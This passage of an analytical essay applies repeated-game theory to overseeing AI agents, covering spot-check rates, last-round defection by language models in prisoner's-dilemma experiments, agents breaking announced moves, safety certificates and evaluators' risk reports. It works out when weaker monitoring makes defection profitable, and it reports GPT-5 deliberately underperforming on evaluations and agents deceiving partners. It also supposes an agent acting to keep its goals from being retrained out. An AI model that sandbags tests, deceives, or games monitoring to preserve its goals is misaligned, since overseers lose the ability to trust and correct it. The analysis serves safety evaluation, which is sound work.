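The last fraction is the expected number of rounds in which the exploiter earns T, including the one in which the partner finds out. With T = 1.5, θ = 3, n = 17 and ε = 0.1, the exploiter earns 15.2 if the partner checks one round in ten and 20.2 if it checks one in twenty. A player that cooperated in all 20 rounds would earn 20, so halving the rate of spot checks makes betrayal more profitable than cooperation.

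Even so, Perret and colleagues find that reduced monitoring can spread through a population and increase cooperation, especially where monitoring is costly and the temptation to defect is high. Their agents copy whichever strategies earn more on average, but an overseer with a single agent has no such average to rely on.

### Payoffs that behavior does not reveal

The evaluator can't learn the agent's payoffs just by watching it, because many different payoffs would produce the same behavior. Researchers who try to infer goals from conduct call this problem *partial identifiability*. The honest-work game has a stark example, again with γ = 0.9:

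| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff from an honest month | 1 | 0.1 |
| Payoff from a month of defection | 5 | 0.05 |
| Always honest, detection 0.5 | 10 | 1 |
| Defect once, then honest, detection 0.5 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Defect every month, detection 0.5 | 9.09 | 0.09 |
| Gain from defecting once, detection 0.1 | +3.1 | −0.14 |

Agent A gets five times as much from defection as from honest work, while Agent B would rather work honestly even if nobody were watching. Yet when the detection probability is 0.5, every plan is worth 9 more to A than to B, so the two agents rank all plans in the same order and by the same margins.

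We can turn A's payoffs into B's by charging the agent 9 at the start of each month in which it is running and refunding 9 at the start of the next month if it is still running. At the start of a month, the coming refund is worth 8.1 if the agent is honest and 4.05 on average if it defects. The payoff for honesty therefore falls from 1 to 0.1, and the payoff for defection falls from 5 to 0.05. Over any plan, each refund cancels the charge made at the same time, so only the first charge of 9 remains.

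An evaluator can't tell the two agents apart through any experiment with this overseer, even if the agents sometimes make mistakes and make fewer when more is at stake. The evaluator has to change the overseer. If the chance of detection falls to 0.1, A has a good reason to defect but B still doesn't.

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, ran into a similar ambiguity when they fitted payoffs to the moves of agents built on Google's Gemini Pro. In one of their games, two firms choose how much to produce, and each earns 15 minus the total output on every unit. The firms do best jointly if each produces 3.75, but in the Nash equilibrium each produces 5. Yao and colleagues assume that an agent adds its partner's profit to its own with some weight a, and dislikes producing a different amount from its partner with some weight m. If the agent produces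 x and its partner produces y, its best choice satisfies

> 15 − 2x − y − ay − m(x − y) = 0.

This is one equation with two unknowns. In round nine of a run that Yao and colleagues describe, an agent produced 4.5 against a partner producing 3.75. They read this as a = 0.6 with m = 0, meaning the agent still cares about its partner's profit. But a = 0 with m = 3 fits equally well, and that agent doesn't care about its partner's profit at all. In the last round, an agent produced 5.25, the most profitable reply to 4.5. If neither weight can be negative, that choice fits only if both are zero. Yao and colleagues also let the weights change from round to round, which makes the next move hard to predict even though almost any move is easy to describe afterwards.

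### Certifying a class of payoffs

Instead of guessing the payoffs, an evaluator can certify every agent whose payoffs fall within some range. Let an honest month pay h, a month of defection pay D, and a month after shutdown pay s, which has been 0 until now. "Always honest" passes if

> D ≤ h + γq(h − s)/(1 − γ).

With h = 1, s = 0, γ = 0.9 and q = 0.5, this gives the familiar threshold of 5.5. One calculation therefore covers every agent with D at most 5.5, and the evaluator doesn't need to know the agent's exact D.

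The range can include uncertainty about the other payoffs too. For a given policy, overseer and γ, each action's advantage is a weighted sum of the payoffs, with fixed weights. If the policy passes with two sets of payoffs, it also passes with any weighted average of them, so the evaluator only needs to test the extremes. Suppose the payoff is between 0.8 and 1.2 for an honest month and at most 0.2 for a month after shutdown. The worst case is h = 0.8 and s = 0.2, and the certificate covers any D up to 3.5.

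No certificate can cover every possible payoff. If an agent doesn't mind being shut down, s equals h and the agent gains by defecting whenever D is above h, no matter how patient it is or how good the monitoring is. The evaluator therefore needs a reason to think the agent belongs to the certified class. A spending limit might provide one if the agent wants money, but not if it wants to sabotage the project for its own sake.

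### Averages from games with a known end

Even with the right payoffs, a learned agent may defect at a loss or pass up a profitable defection. Researchers have looked for both behaviors in repeated games between language models, mostly the *prisoner's dilemma*. In any single round of that game, each player does better by defecting, but the two do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

The largest of these experiments is by Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, who tested 25 models on 38 games. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, the prompt gives the payoffs, the full history and the number of rounds. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting in round ten therefore gains 2 points against a partner who cooperates and 1 against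 a partner who defects, and nobody can retaliate. Across the ten-round cooperation games, the models behaved very differently:

| Player | Cooperation before the last round | Cooperation in round ten |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99–100% in round one | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% in round one, above 54% through round nine | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | Below 3% throughout | Below 3% |
| People in earlier experiments | Declining | Usually 10–20% |

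An evaluator who used the game's points as payoffs would predict that every model defects in round ten. That prediction is right for Gemini 3 Pro but wrong more than half the time for Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, but can't rule out that they don't reason backward from the end. The evaluator had the wrong payoffs if the models do value cooperation; otherwise, the models passed up a profitable defection.

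Gemini 3 Pro's average pattern resembles a policy that does very well against some partners. Against a partner that plays tit-for-tat, cooperating for all ten rounds earns 30 points, cooperating for nine and defecting in the tenth earns 32, and defecting in both the ninth and tenth earns 30. "Cooperate for nine rounds, then defect" passes every single-step check against this partner, just as "honest for six months, then defect" did against the relaxed overseer.

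These averages cover many kinds of partners, including fixed strategies that always defect, so some of the decline before round ten may be retaliation. They also differ greatly between versions of a model. Overall cooperation fell from 50% for OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, and rose from 8% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash. A developer who updates the model behind an agent can't assume the old results still hold.

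Weaker models have given mixed results. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), groups of three agents, built on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, mostly stopped cooperating in the final rounds of a ten-round game. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found no last-round defection in models with up to 32 billion parameters. Its largest instruction-tuned model cooperated more when chance decided whether the game continued than when the game had a fixed end, but it did not play differently as the end approached. The description of the game seemed to determine how it played throughout, which would make it miss a profitable defection at the end.

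### Three episodes of last-round defection

Individual games can show how a late defection develops, but not how common it is. *M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a ten-round prisoner's dilemma between GPT-5.1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Thinking. Both were told the number of rounds and could exchange short messages before each move. Kimi cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth.

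Xie and colleagues scored Kimi's moves by fixed rules and had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, score its explanations and messages. All scores run from 0 to 100:

| Rounds | Cooperative behavior | Concern for others in its reasoning | Self-interest in its reasoning | Cooperative tone | Strength of commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 95 | 88 | 34 | 91 | 79 |
| 4–9 | 93 | 71 | 63 | 86 | 55 |
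| 10 | 12 | 28 | 94 | 61 | 22 |

An evaluator who saw only the moves would have had almost no warning, because the behavior score fell by just two points before the last round. Over the same period, the self-interest score nearly doubled and the commitments grew vaguer. But the reasoning scores are based on explanations that Kimi wrote, which may not reflect how it chose its moves.

In a second example from Xie and colleagues, the agent wrote in round nine that it would keep cooperating to the end, then defected in round ten.

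Older models can also defect in the last round. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) reproduces the reasoning of an agent based on Mixtral, an older open-weight model, in the last round of a three-round game. Its partner had cooperated in both earlier rounds. The agent carried out the one-shot check for the final round on its own. It reasoned that the partner would have no later round in which to respond, so defecting would give it the higher score whatever the partner did.

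### Hidden and random endings

If players don't know when a game will end, they can't reason back from a known last round, and cooperation can be in their interest throughout. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models played a 15-round prisoner's dilemma whose prompt gave the current round but not the total. Average cooperation stayed between 89% and 95% through round 15. The first version of the paper compared this with the equilibrium of a game with a known end, in which both players always defect. The revised version withdraws that comparison because the models were playing a different game. They couldn't know that round 15 was the last, so their high cooperation in that round doesn't show that they passed up a profitable defection.

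Random endings are easier to analyze because the players can know the odds. *Interactive Benchmarks* (Yue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes a Trust Game in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other loses 1. After every round, the game continues with probability δ, which is given in the prompt.

Suppose the partner cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever. Cooperating throughout is worth 2/(1 − δ) and defecting immediately is worth 3, so cooperating is at least as good if δ is at least 1/3. Every δ that Yue and colleagues tried was at least 0.7, well above this threshold. But the six models they tested averaged between 1.65 and 1.87 points per round, compared with 2 for constant mutual cooperation. Only two of the six did better than the simple rule of never forgiving a defection.

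The printed games show how early defection can lower both players' scores. Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 played each other ten times with δ = 0.8. Gemini cooperated in the first round of every game. In five games, both models cooperated throughout. In the other five, DeepSeek defected in the first round and cooperation never recovered. Each model earned 12 points over the 37 rounds of those five games, compared with the 74 each would have earned if both had always cooperated.

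Given how Gemini responded, DeepSeek's opening defections were mistakes that lowered its payoff. They would have been sensible if Gemini was going to defect anyway. When both players always defect, neither gains by cooperating once, so that pair of policies also passes every check. An evaluator who showed that cooperation passes would have found one equilibrium without learning which one the players would reach. The honest-work game avoids this problem only if the agent correctly expects the overseer to follow its stated policy.

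### Broken announcements

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked in *When Agents Lie* whether agents plan their deviations in advance. Groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the others, and then chose what to do. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick.

How often a model broke its announcements depended heavily on the game. In groups made up of a single model, the rate ranged from 15% to 97% for GPT-5.2, from 0% to 62% for Claude and from 10% to 99% for Llama. In the games with the highest rates, more than 90% of the broken announcements already appeared in the private plan. GPT-5.2 was an exception in a game where everybody loses unless one player volunteers to bear a cost. Its rate there rose from 10% in the first round to more than 30% by the fifth. It had planned fewer than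 5% of these deviations, so an evaluator who read only its private plans would have missed most of them.

An agent that breaks its announcement isn't necessarily defecting. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, each diner does best by ordering the expensive meal, but all are better off if everyone orders the cheap one. Llama agents broke 98% of their announcements by announcing the expensive meal and then ordering the cheap one. Each agent passed up a profitable deviation almost every round by not ordering the expensive meal, and they earned 2.99 each, compared with 2.00 if all had ordered it.

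The opposite happened when a Claude agent joined four GPT-5.2 agents. At first the GPT-5.2 agents nearly always announced the cheap meal and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round they truthfully announced the expensive meal. Their stated trust in one another also increased, but they kept ordering the expensive meal throughout.

### Learning to respond well

Agents that make mistakes at first may come to follow their incentives as they gain experience. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) gives conditions under which reasoning agents in an infinitely repeated game eventually play almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium. The agents must update their beliefs about one another by Bayes' rule, must not have ruled out the course that play actually takes, and must eventually choose nearly the best continuation given their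 beliefs. Kang also excludes games with certain payoff structures.

The agents don't have to respond perfectly. Kang treats a language model as an agent that samples one strategy its partner might be using, according to how likely it considers each, and plays the best response to it. If payoffs range from 0 to 1 per period, this lowers the agent's payoff by at most the probability that two independent guesses would differ. For example, if the agent gives one strategy a probability of 90% and another 10%, the loss is at most 1 − 0.9² − 0.1² = 0.18 per period, and it shrinks as evidence accumulates. The proof for this kind of agent also requires that the partner's true strategy be among those the agent considers possible.

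Agents that predict only the next move and respond to it may learn only how to play a single round, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. Kang's experiments with Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open-weight model, agree with the theory, but the agents that planned ahead relied on a separate procedure to simulate possible strategies against the model's guess about the opponent and choose the best one.

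The theorem puts no bound on how long an agent takes to respond well, and it covers only histories that actually occur. Both limits matter in the honest-work game, where an agent that never defects never finds out how good the monitoring is. Suppose D is 5 and the true detection probability is 0.1, but the agent believes it is 0.5. The agent will stay honest, although a single defection would gain it 3.1, and nothing it sees while honest will correct the mistake. A leaked document about the monitoring system could suddenly change its behavior.

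### Consequences beyond the current task

In all of these games, the payoffs stop when the game does, but a model may also consider later consequences. Apollo Research tested GPT-5 for deception before the model's release. According to the group's report, *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)*, GPT-5 sometimes deliberately did badly in an evaluation to avoid losing capabilities that it needed for a long-term goal.

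Goals that the testers wrote into the prompt strongly influenced GPT-5's deception, so the tests are weaker evidence of what the model would do without those goals. OpenAI also observed elaborate reasoning about tests and training late in one reinforcement learning run.

Concern for later consequences would change the payoffs in a certificate. An agent with D = 5, as before, gains 4 by defecting in the last month of a fixed contract. Suppose the overseer has a 0.5 probability of catching it, and that if it is caught, the developers will train its goals out of later models a month afterwards. If the agent values the survival of those goals at 8.9 or more, it expects to lose at least 0.9 × 0.5 × 8.9 = 4.005, so honesty is again the better choice. The same concern could also make defection more attractive, for example if the agent could secretly influence the training of its successor.

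GPT-5's behavior in these tests suggests that a model can give up a good result now for a later goal, so it is unsafe to assume that an agent's interests end with its contract. The tests don't measure a discount factor, and they are no better than the questionnaires about money at showing whether a model's patience is steady.

### From ten-round games to deployment

In most of these experiments, the prompt tells the model to earn as many points as it can, so a last-round defection may be what the experimenter asked for rather than an act against an overseer's wishes. Small changes in the instructions can reverse the result. When Yao and colleagues told agents to maximize profit in the current round only, the agents settled into the Nash equilibrium. Agents cooperated when the instructions gave them a multi-round goal and hinted at the benefits of cooperation.

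The games are also much easier to understand than a deployment. The model chooses from two or a few labeled actions with stated payoffs, and it is often told which round is last. The prisoner's dilemma appears in many textbooks, so a model may recall the standard answer or recognize that it is being tested. A deployed agent would have to notice on its own that its contract was ending or that monitoring had weakened, work out what it could gain, and defect without making a mistake. An agent that defects easily in a ten-round game may therefore fail to do so in a real office.

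A model that reliably defects in round ten shows that it can follow the incentive created by a known end, and an evaluator should assume that it could do so elsewhere. Cooperation in round ten is much weaker evidence of safety. The model may be disposed to cooperate, but it may also have failed to think ahead or not have been trying to earn points.

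## What else can evaluators certify about later defection?

The single-step check requires knowing the agent's payoffs, its beliefs and its advantage at every history. Some of these are easier to determine if the agent is very simple or if the overseer changes the terms of the work. An evaluator can also prove something about what the agent will do without analyzing its incentives, or train another agent to look for a profitable defection.

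### Agents with a handful of states

Many policies treat most histories alike. Tit-for-tat, for example, depends only on the other player's last move. In *An Approximate Subgame-Perfect Equilibrium Computation Technique for Repeated Games*, Burkov and Chaib-draa (2010) group histories that lead to the same play from then on. Each group is a state of an *automaton*, a machine with an action for each state and a rule for moving to the next one. If the agent and the overseer both follow automata with finitely many states, the evaluator can cover every history by checking every pair of states.

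Suppose the overseer in the honest-work game gives a warning the first time it detects a defection and shuts the agent down the second time. As before, γ = 0.9, D = 5 and the detection probability is 0.5. The agent is either clean or warned while it is running, so "always honest" needs two comparisons:

- A warned agent that defects once and then works honestly gets 5 + 4.5 = 9.5. Honest work is worth 10, so the check passes.
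- A clean agent gets 5 + 9 = 14, because it can still earn 10 from honest work after a warning. The check fails.

The policy that passes in both states is "defect until warned, then work honestly", which is worth 17.3 to a clean agent.

The same method can test whether a punishment is credible. In a game that Burkov and Chaib-draa describe, both players cooperate until somebody defects and then defect forever. Each gets 2 while both cooperate, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other gets −1. If both defect, player 1 gets 0 and player 2 gets −2. Checking each player in the cooperation state and the punishment state takes four comparisons, and with γ = 0.9 three of them pass. The fourth fails because player 2 loses 2 per period by punishing and would lose only 1 by cooperating. The threat to defect forever is therefore not credible, and neither is a threat to shut an agent down permanently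 for one late report.

Ehud Kalai and William Stanford proved in 1988 that a finite automaton can approximate any subgame-perfect equilibrium of a discounted repeated game. For any tolerance ε, some automaton gives every player an average payoff within ε of the original, and no player can gain more than ε by deviating after any history. In principle, an overseer could replace a complicated agent with an automaton and change the players' payoffs very little. But the theorem doesn't imply that the complicated agent itself behaves like a small automaton.

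A language model whose only memory is its context is a finite automaton too. With 100,000 possible tokens and a context that holds a million, it has about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ states. To merge two of these states, the evaluator would have to show that they lead to the same behavior whatever happens next, which is hard because a single sentence in a long context can change what a model does. Developers could put a small program between the model and the outside world, with modes such as "read only" and "may edit files", and check every mode. These checks would establish what the program permits, but not what the model does within those limits.

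A preference for simplicity can also weaken the overseer. Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied players who want the highest average payoff and, among equally good automata, prefer the one with the fewest states. He found that such players cannot sustain cooperation. If both always cooperated, neither would ever use the state that punishes defection, so each would remove it, and the other could then defect without being punished. An overseer who abandons a shutdown procedure because it has never been needed runs a similar risk.

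### Changing the terms of the work

An overseer can sometimes make the principle's conditions hold by design, for example by capping the stakes. In the earlier example where the temptation D grew by 10% per period, "always honest" failed from period 11, when D passed 5.5. If the overseer never gives the agent work for which D exceeds 5, "always honest" passes in every period, but somebody else has to do the most valuable work.

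Even a cap set too high for honesty to pass guarantees continuity at infinity if the agent discounts. But the cap has to cover what the agent can build up over time. In the example with three preparations, the agent gains nothing from the preparations, and "always honest" passes only if the final act yields 10 or less. Several agents that each stay under a cap might also exceed it together.

Another option is to settle everything within the period. Suppose the agent receives all the gains and penalties from a month's work before the month ends, and nothing carries over. No plan can then span two months, and the agent's patience doesn't matter because nothing is delayed. The drawback is that the threat of shutdown no longer deters it. The overseer needs a fine F large enough that

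> 1 ≥ D − qF.

With D = 5, the fine must be at least 8 if the detection probability q is 0.5, and at least 40 if q is 0.1. The overseer therefore needs something of that value to take away, and it must detect the defection before settling the account. This won't work for sabotage discovered a year later, or for research whose value takes years to judge. It is also hard to ensure that nothing carries over, since a password that the agent copied in March may still work in June.

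The overseer can also end the work at random. A contract with a 1-in-12 chance of ending after each month lasts a year on average, the same length as a fixed twelve-month contract. At D = 3, "always honest" fails in the last month of the fixed contract, when the agent has no future payoff to lose. Under the random contract, the combined discount factor is 0.9 × 11/12 = 0.825 and the threshold is 3.36, so "always honest" passes in every month.

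But random endings also weaken deterrence, and at D = 5 honesty fails in every month of this contract. The overseer loses some useful agents early and must prevent the agent from predicting or influencing the draw.

None of these changes tells the evaluator what the agent values.

### Proving what the agent will do

An evaluator can prove that an agent will never reach a forbidden state without knowing the agent's payoffs. The simplest proof uses an *invariant*, a set of states that includes the starting state, excludes every forbidden state, and cannot be left in a single step. No sequence of steps can then leave the set, so the agent never reaches a forbidden state.

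Suppose an agent can be working, finished, or in a forbidden state where it has disabled a monitor. If a working agent can only keep working or finish, and a finished agent stays finished, then "working or finished" is an invariant. Checking one step from each of these two states proves that the agent never disables the monitor.

Now suppose that a working agent continues with probability 0.9 each day, finishes with probability 0.099 and disables the monitor with probability 0.001. The evaluator can no longer prove that it never will, but can limit the risk with a *supermartingale*. This assigns each state a number W, never negative, whose expected value doesn't rise from one step to the next. Let W be 0.01 for working, 0 for finished and 1 for forbidden. If the agent is working today, the expected value of W tomorrow is

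> 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.099 × 0 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.01,

the same as today. The other two states are permanent, so W doesn't change there. The expected value therefore stays at or below 0.01 however long the agent runs. If the chance that it had disabled the monitor ever rose above 1%, those cases alone would push the expected value above 0.01. The lifetime risk is therefore at most 1%.

Suppose instead that the work never finishes and the agent continues with probability 0.999 each day. The number w for the working state must then satisfy w ≥ 0.999w + 0.001, so w is at least 1. The certificate gives no useful limit because none exists. An agent that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of disabling the monitor every day, forever, will eventually disable it.

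Like the one-shot deviation principle, these methods use conditions on single steps to prove something about endless play. They don't need γ, the agent's payoffs or continuity at infinity. But grouping histories is as risky here as it was for single-step checks. If the agent is much more likely to disable the monitor in one of the histories that count as "working", the figure of 0.001 and the certificate are both wrong. Evaluators also have to prove everything again if the agent is retrained.

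Researchers have produced such certificates for neural networks that control systems such as robots. A common method trains a second network to compute W while another program searches for states where the one-step condition fails. Those states become new training examples, and the process repeats until the program proves that none remain.

*Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) trained controllers and certificates together for four systems with random noise. Each controller had to reach a target and avoid an unsafe region with probability at least 0.95. The method succeeded on all four systems, and in simulation every controller reached its target safely in every run. One system was a noisy version of the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, whose state consists of three numbers. The method divides the space of possible states into cells. A uniform grid with 100 divisions per number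 would need a million cells for three numbers and 10²⁰ for ten, although other ways of dividing the space can use fewer.

Certificates can also cover recurring duties. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) covers requirements of the form "if A happens infinitely often, so does B". For example, if an agent keeps submitting changes for review, it must keep getting approvals. The certificate combines an invariant with a W that falls by at least a fixed amount on average whenever A holds and B doesn't. When neither holds, W must not rise on average.

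Abate and colleagues show that reinforcement learning can supply a suitable W. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for every step it spends at the goal, never leaves the goal once it arrives, and has a discount factor γ of 0.9. The value V of its policy is 10 at the goal, 9 one step away, 8.1 two steps away and 7.29 three steps away. Setting W = 1/(1 − γ) − V gives 0, 1, 1.9 and 2.71, so W falls with each step towards the goal. A learning algorithm that estimates V therefore also produces a candidate certificate, which someone still has to check.

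The proof needs a policy that already meets the requirement and a limit on the average time it takes to reach the goal. Abate and colleagues tested the idea on a small grid world where they could calculate V exactly. They note that existing methods for finding certificates scale poorly to large or continuous state spaces, and hope that learning V from data will help.

*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) covers checking a certificate while the system runs, which could be less demanding. But a monitor that checks only the states an agent visits can't rule out a failure in the next state. For a language model, an evaluator would also need a usable way to describe a state that may consist of a million tokens of text rather than three numbers.

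### Searching for a profitable plan

The evaluator could instead train an agent to defect. Finbarr Timbers and colleagues introduced a similar method for game-playing programs in 2020. They held one program fixed and trained an opponent to exploit its weaknesses. In some cases the fixed program was a version of DeepMind's AlphaZero. Here, the evaluator would hold the overseer's policy fixed and give the learner the payoffs that the evaluator thinks the agent has.

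If the learner finds a plan that earns more than honest work, a profitable defection exists, at least in the simulation and for those payoffs. The plan's gain is a lower bound on the most the agent could gain, since the learner may have missed a better plan.

A learner's failure to find a plan for later defection does not prove that no such plan exists. A learner that chooses at random between honest work and preparation will make three preparations in a row about one time in eight. If the plan needs 20, it will complete them about once in a million attempts, and every incomplete attempt teaches it that preparation loses reward. Starting the search off-path would help, but the evaluator would have to guess which preparations matter.

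A search can find a better plan that single-step checks miss. When an agent forgot its first choice, "both left" passed every single-step check, although "both right" earned twice the reward. A learner that can change its whole policy at once could find "both right". If a search succeeds, the evaluator also has to secure the resulting program, which has been trained to defeat the overseer.

### Questions that no program can answer

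Even unlimited computing power wouldn't always produce a best response. A computer can carry out some strategies to which no computer program is a best response. Knoblauch studied such strategies in *Computable Strategies for Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1994), and John Nachbar and William Zame proved in *Non-computable Strategies and Discounted Repeated Games* (1996) that they exist in many discounted repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma.

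For example, suppose the overseer goes through a list of all possible programs. Each month it asks the agent to guess whether the next program will print 0 or 1. It also runs the earlier programs a little further, and when one prints an answer, it rewards the agent if the guess was right. There is no penalty for guessing. A best response would have to be right about every program that ever prints 0 or 1. No program can do this, because the list includes one that works out what the agent will guess about it and prints the opposite.

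Discounting limits how much this matters, because an evaluator who accepts a small error can ignore the far future. For γ = 0.9, the horizon found earlier was 44 months, so a program could come within 0.1 of the optimum by trying every sequence of guesses for those months, though the search could take far too long in practice.

Proofs about conduct have a similar limit. Nayebi (2025) proves in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate its safety constraints. For any computer program, one can build an agent that does nothing while the program runs and misbehaves if the program stops. Deciding whether such an agent will ever misbehave would therefore also decide whether the program will ever stop, which is the *halting problem*, and no program can solve that in general. An evaluator can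 still prove that a particular agent is safe, as in the three-state example.

The question becomes decidable when the number of steps is fixed, and Nayebi argues that a randomized test can answer it in a reasonable time. But his definition of safety requires the chance of a violation to be exactly zero, and sampling can't distinguish a zero chance from a one-in-a-trillion chance. Sampling gives only an upper limit on the chance of a violation, such as the 3/n limit after n clean test runs.

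Nayebi also proposes building an agent with known payoffs instead of inferring them. The agent maximizes a weighted sum of five goals, which are, in order of priority, waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The gaps between the weights are large enough that success at the task can't make up for breaking a safety rule. In a one-round game, an agent that maximizes this sum exactly will always wait for approval.

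For a game of T rounds, Nayebi allows for errors in what the agent has learned and in how it plans. The chance that it ever acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step is at most the combined error, times a constant that depends on the weights, times

> 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹.

This factor grows quickly because late violations barely lower the agent's discounted total as seen from round one. A nearly optimal plan may therefore still include a violation in round ten. With γ = 0.05, the factor for ten rounds is about 540 billion.

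Such a low γ is not an arbitrary choice. The theorem requires every safety margin to exceed 2Sγ/(1 − γ), where S is roughly the sum of the five weights. The margin for irreversible effects is smaller than the fourth weight. S is more than four times the fourth weight, because the first three are all larger. The condition can therefore hold only if

> 1 > 8γ/(1 − γ),

which means γ < 1/9. An agent this impatient has little reason to prepare a defection for later. Nayebi suggests widening the gaps between the weights for more patient agents, but that can't satisfy this condition, because S always remains more than four times the fourth weight.

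### What evaluators rely on now

Developers and outside evaluators argue from several kinds of evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its case about misaligned models on eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which would help them do harm unnoticed. Others concern how likely severe misalignment is and whether safeguards would limit the damage. The eight do not include a claim that defection would be unprofitable for the models.

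The closest match to late defection is what Anthropic calls context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in certain circumstances. The report claims that the expected harm from severe cases unknown to Anthropic is low, but acknowledges that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects.

In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed this case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought, based on examples missing from the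 public version, that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

An argument from limited capabilities can be strong because it may not depend on what the agent wants. An agent that can't carry out the final act of a plan can't gain from that act, whatever its payoffs. If the agent can defect, but only clumsily, the argument depends on detection. With γ = 0.9 and D = 5, "always honest" passes as long as the overseer detects at least 44% of defections. If the agent gets better at hiding, detection can fall below that level even if its goals stay the same.

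Such an argument has to be renewed as models improve. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on much more non-public information and again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.
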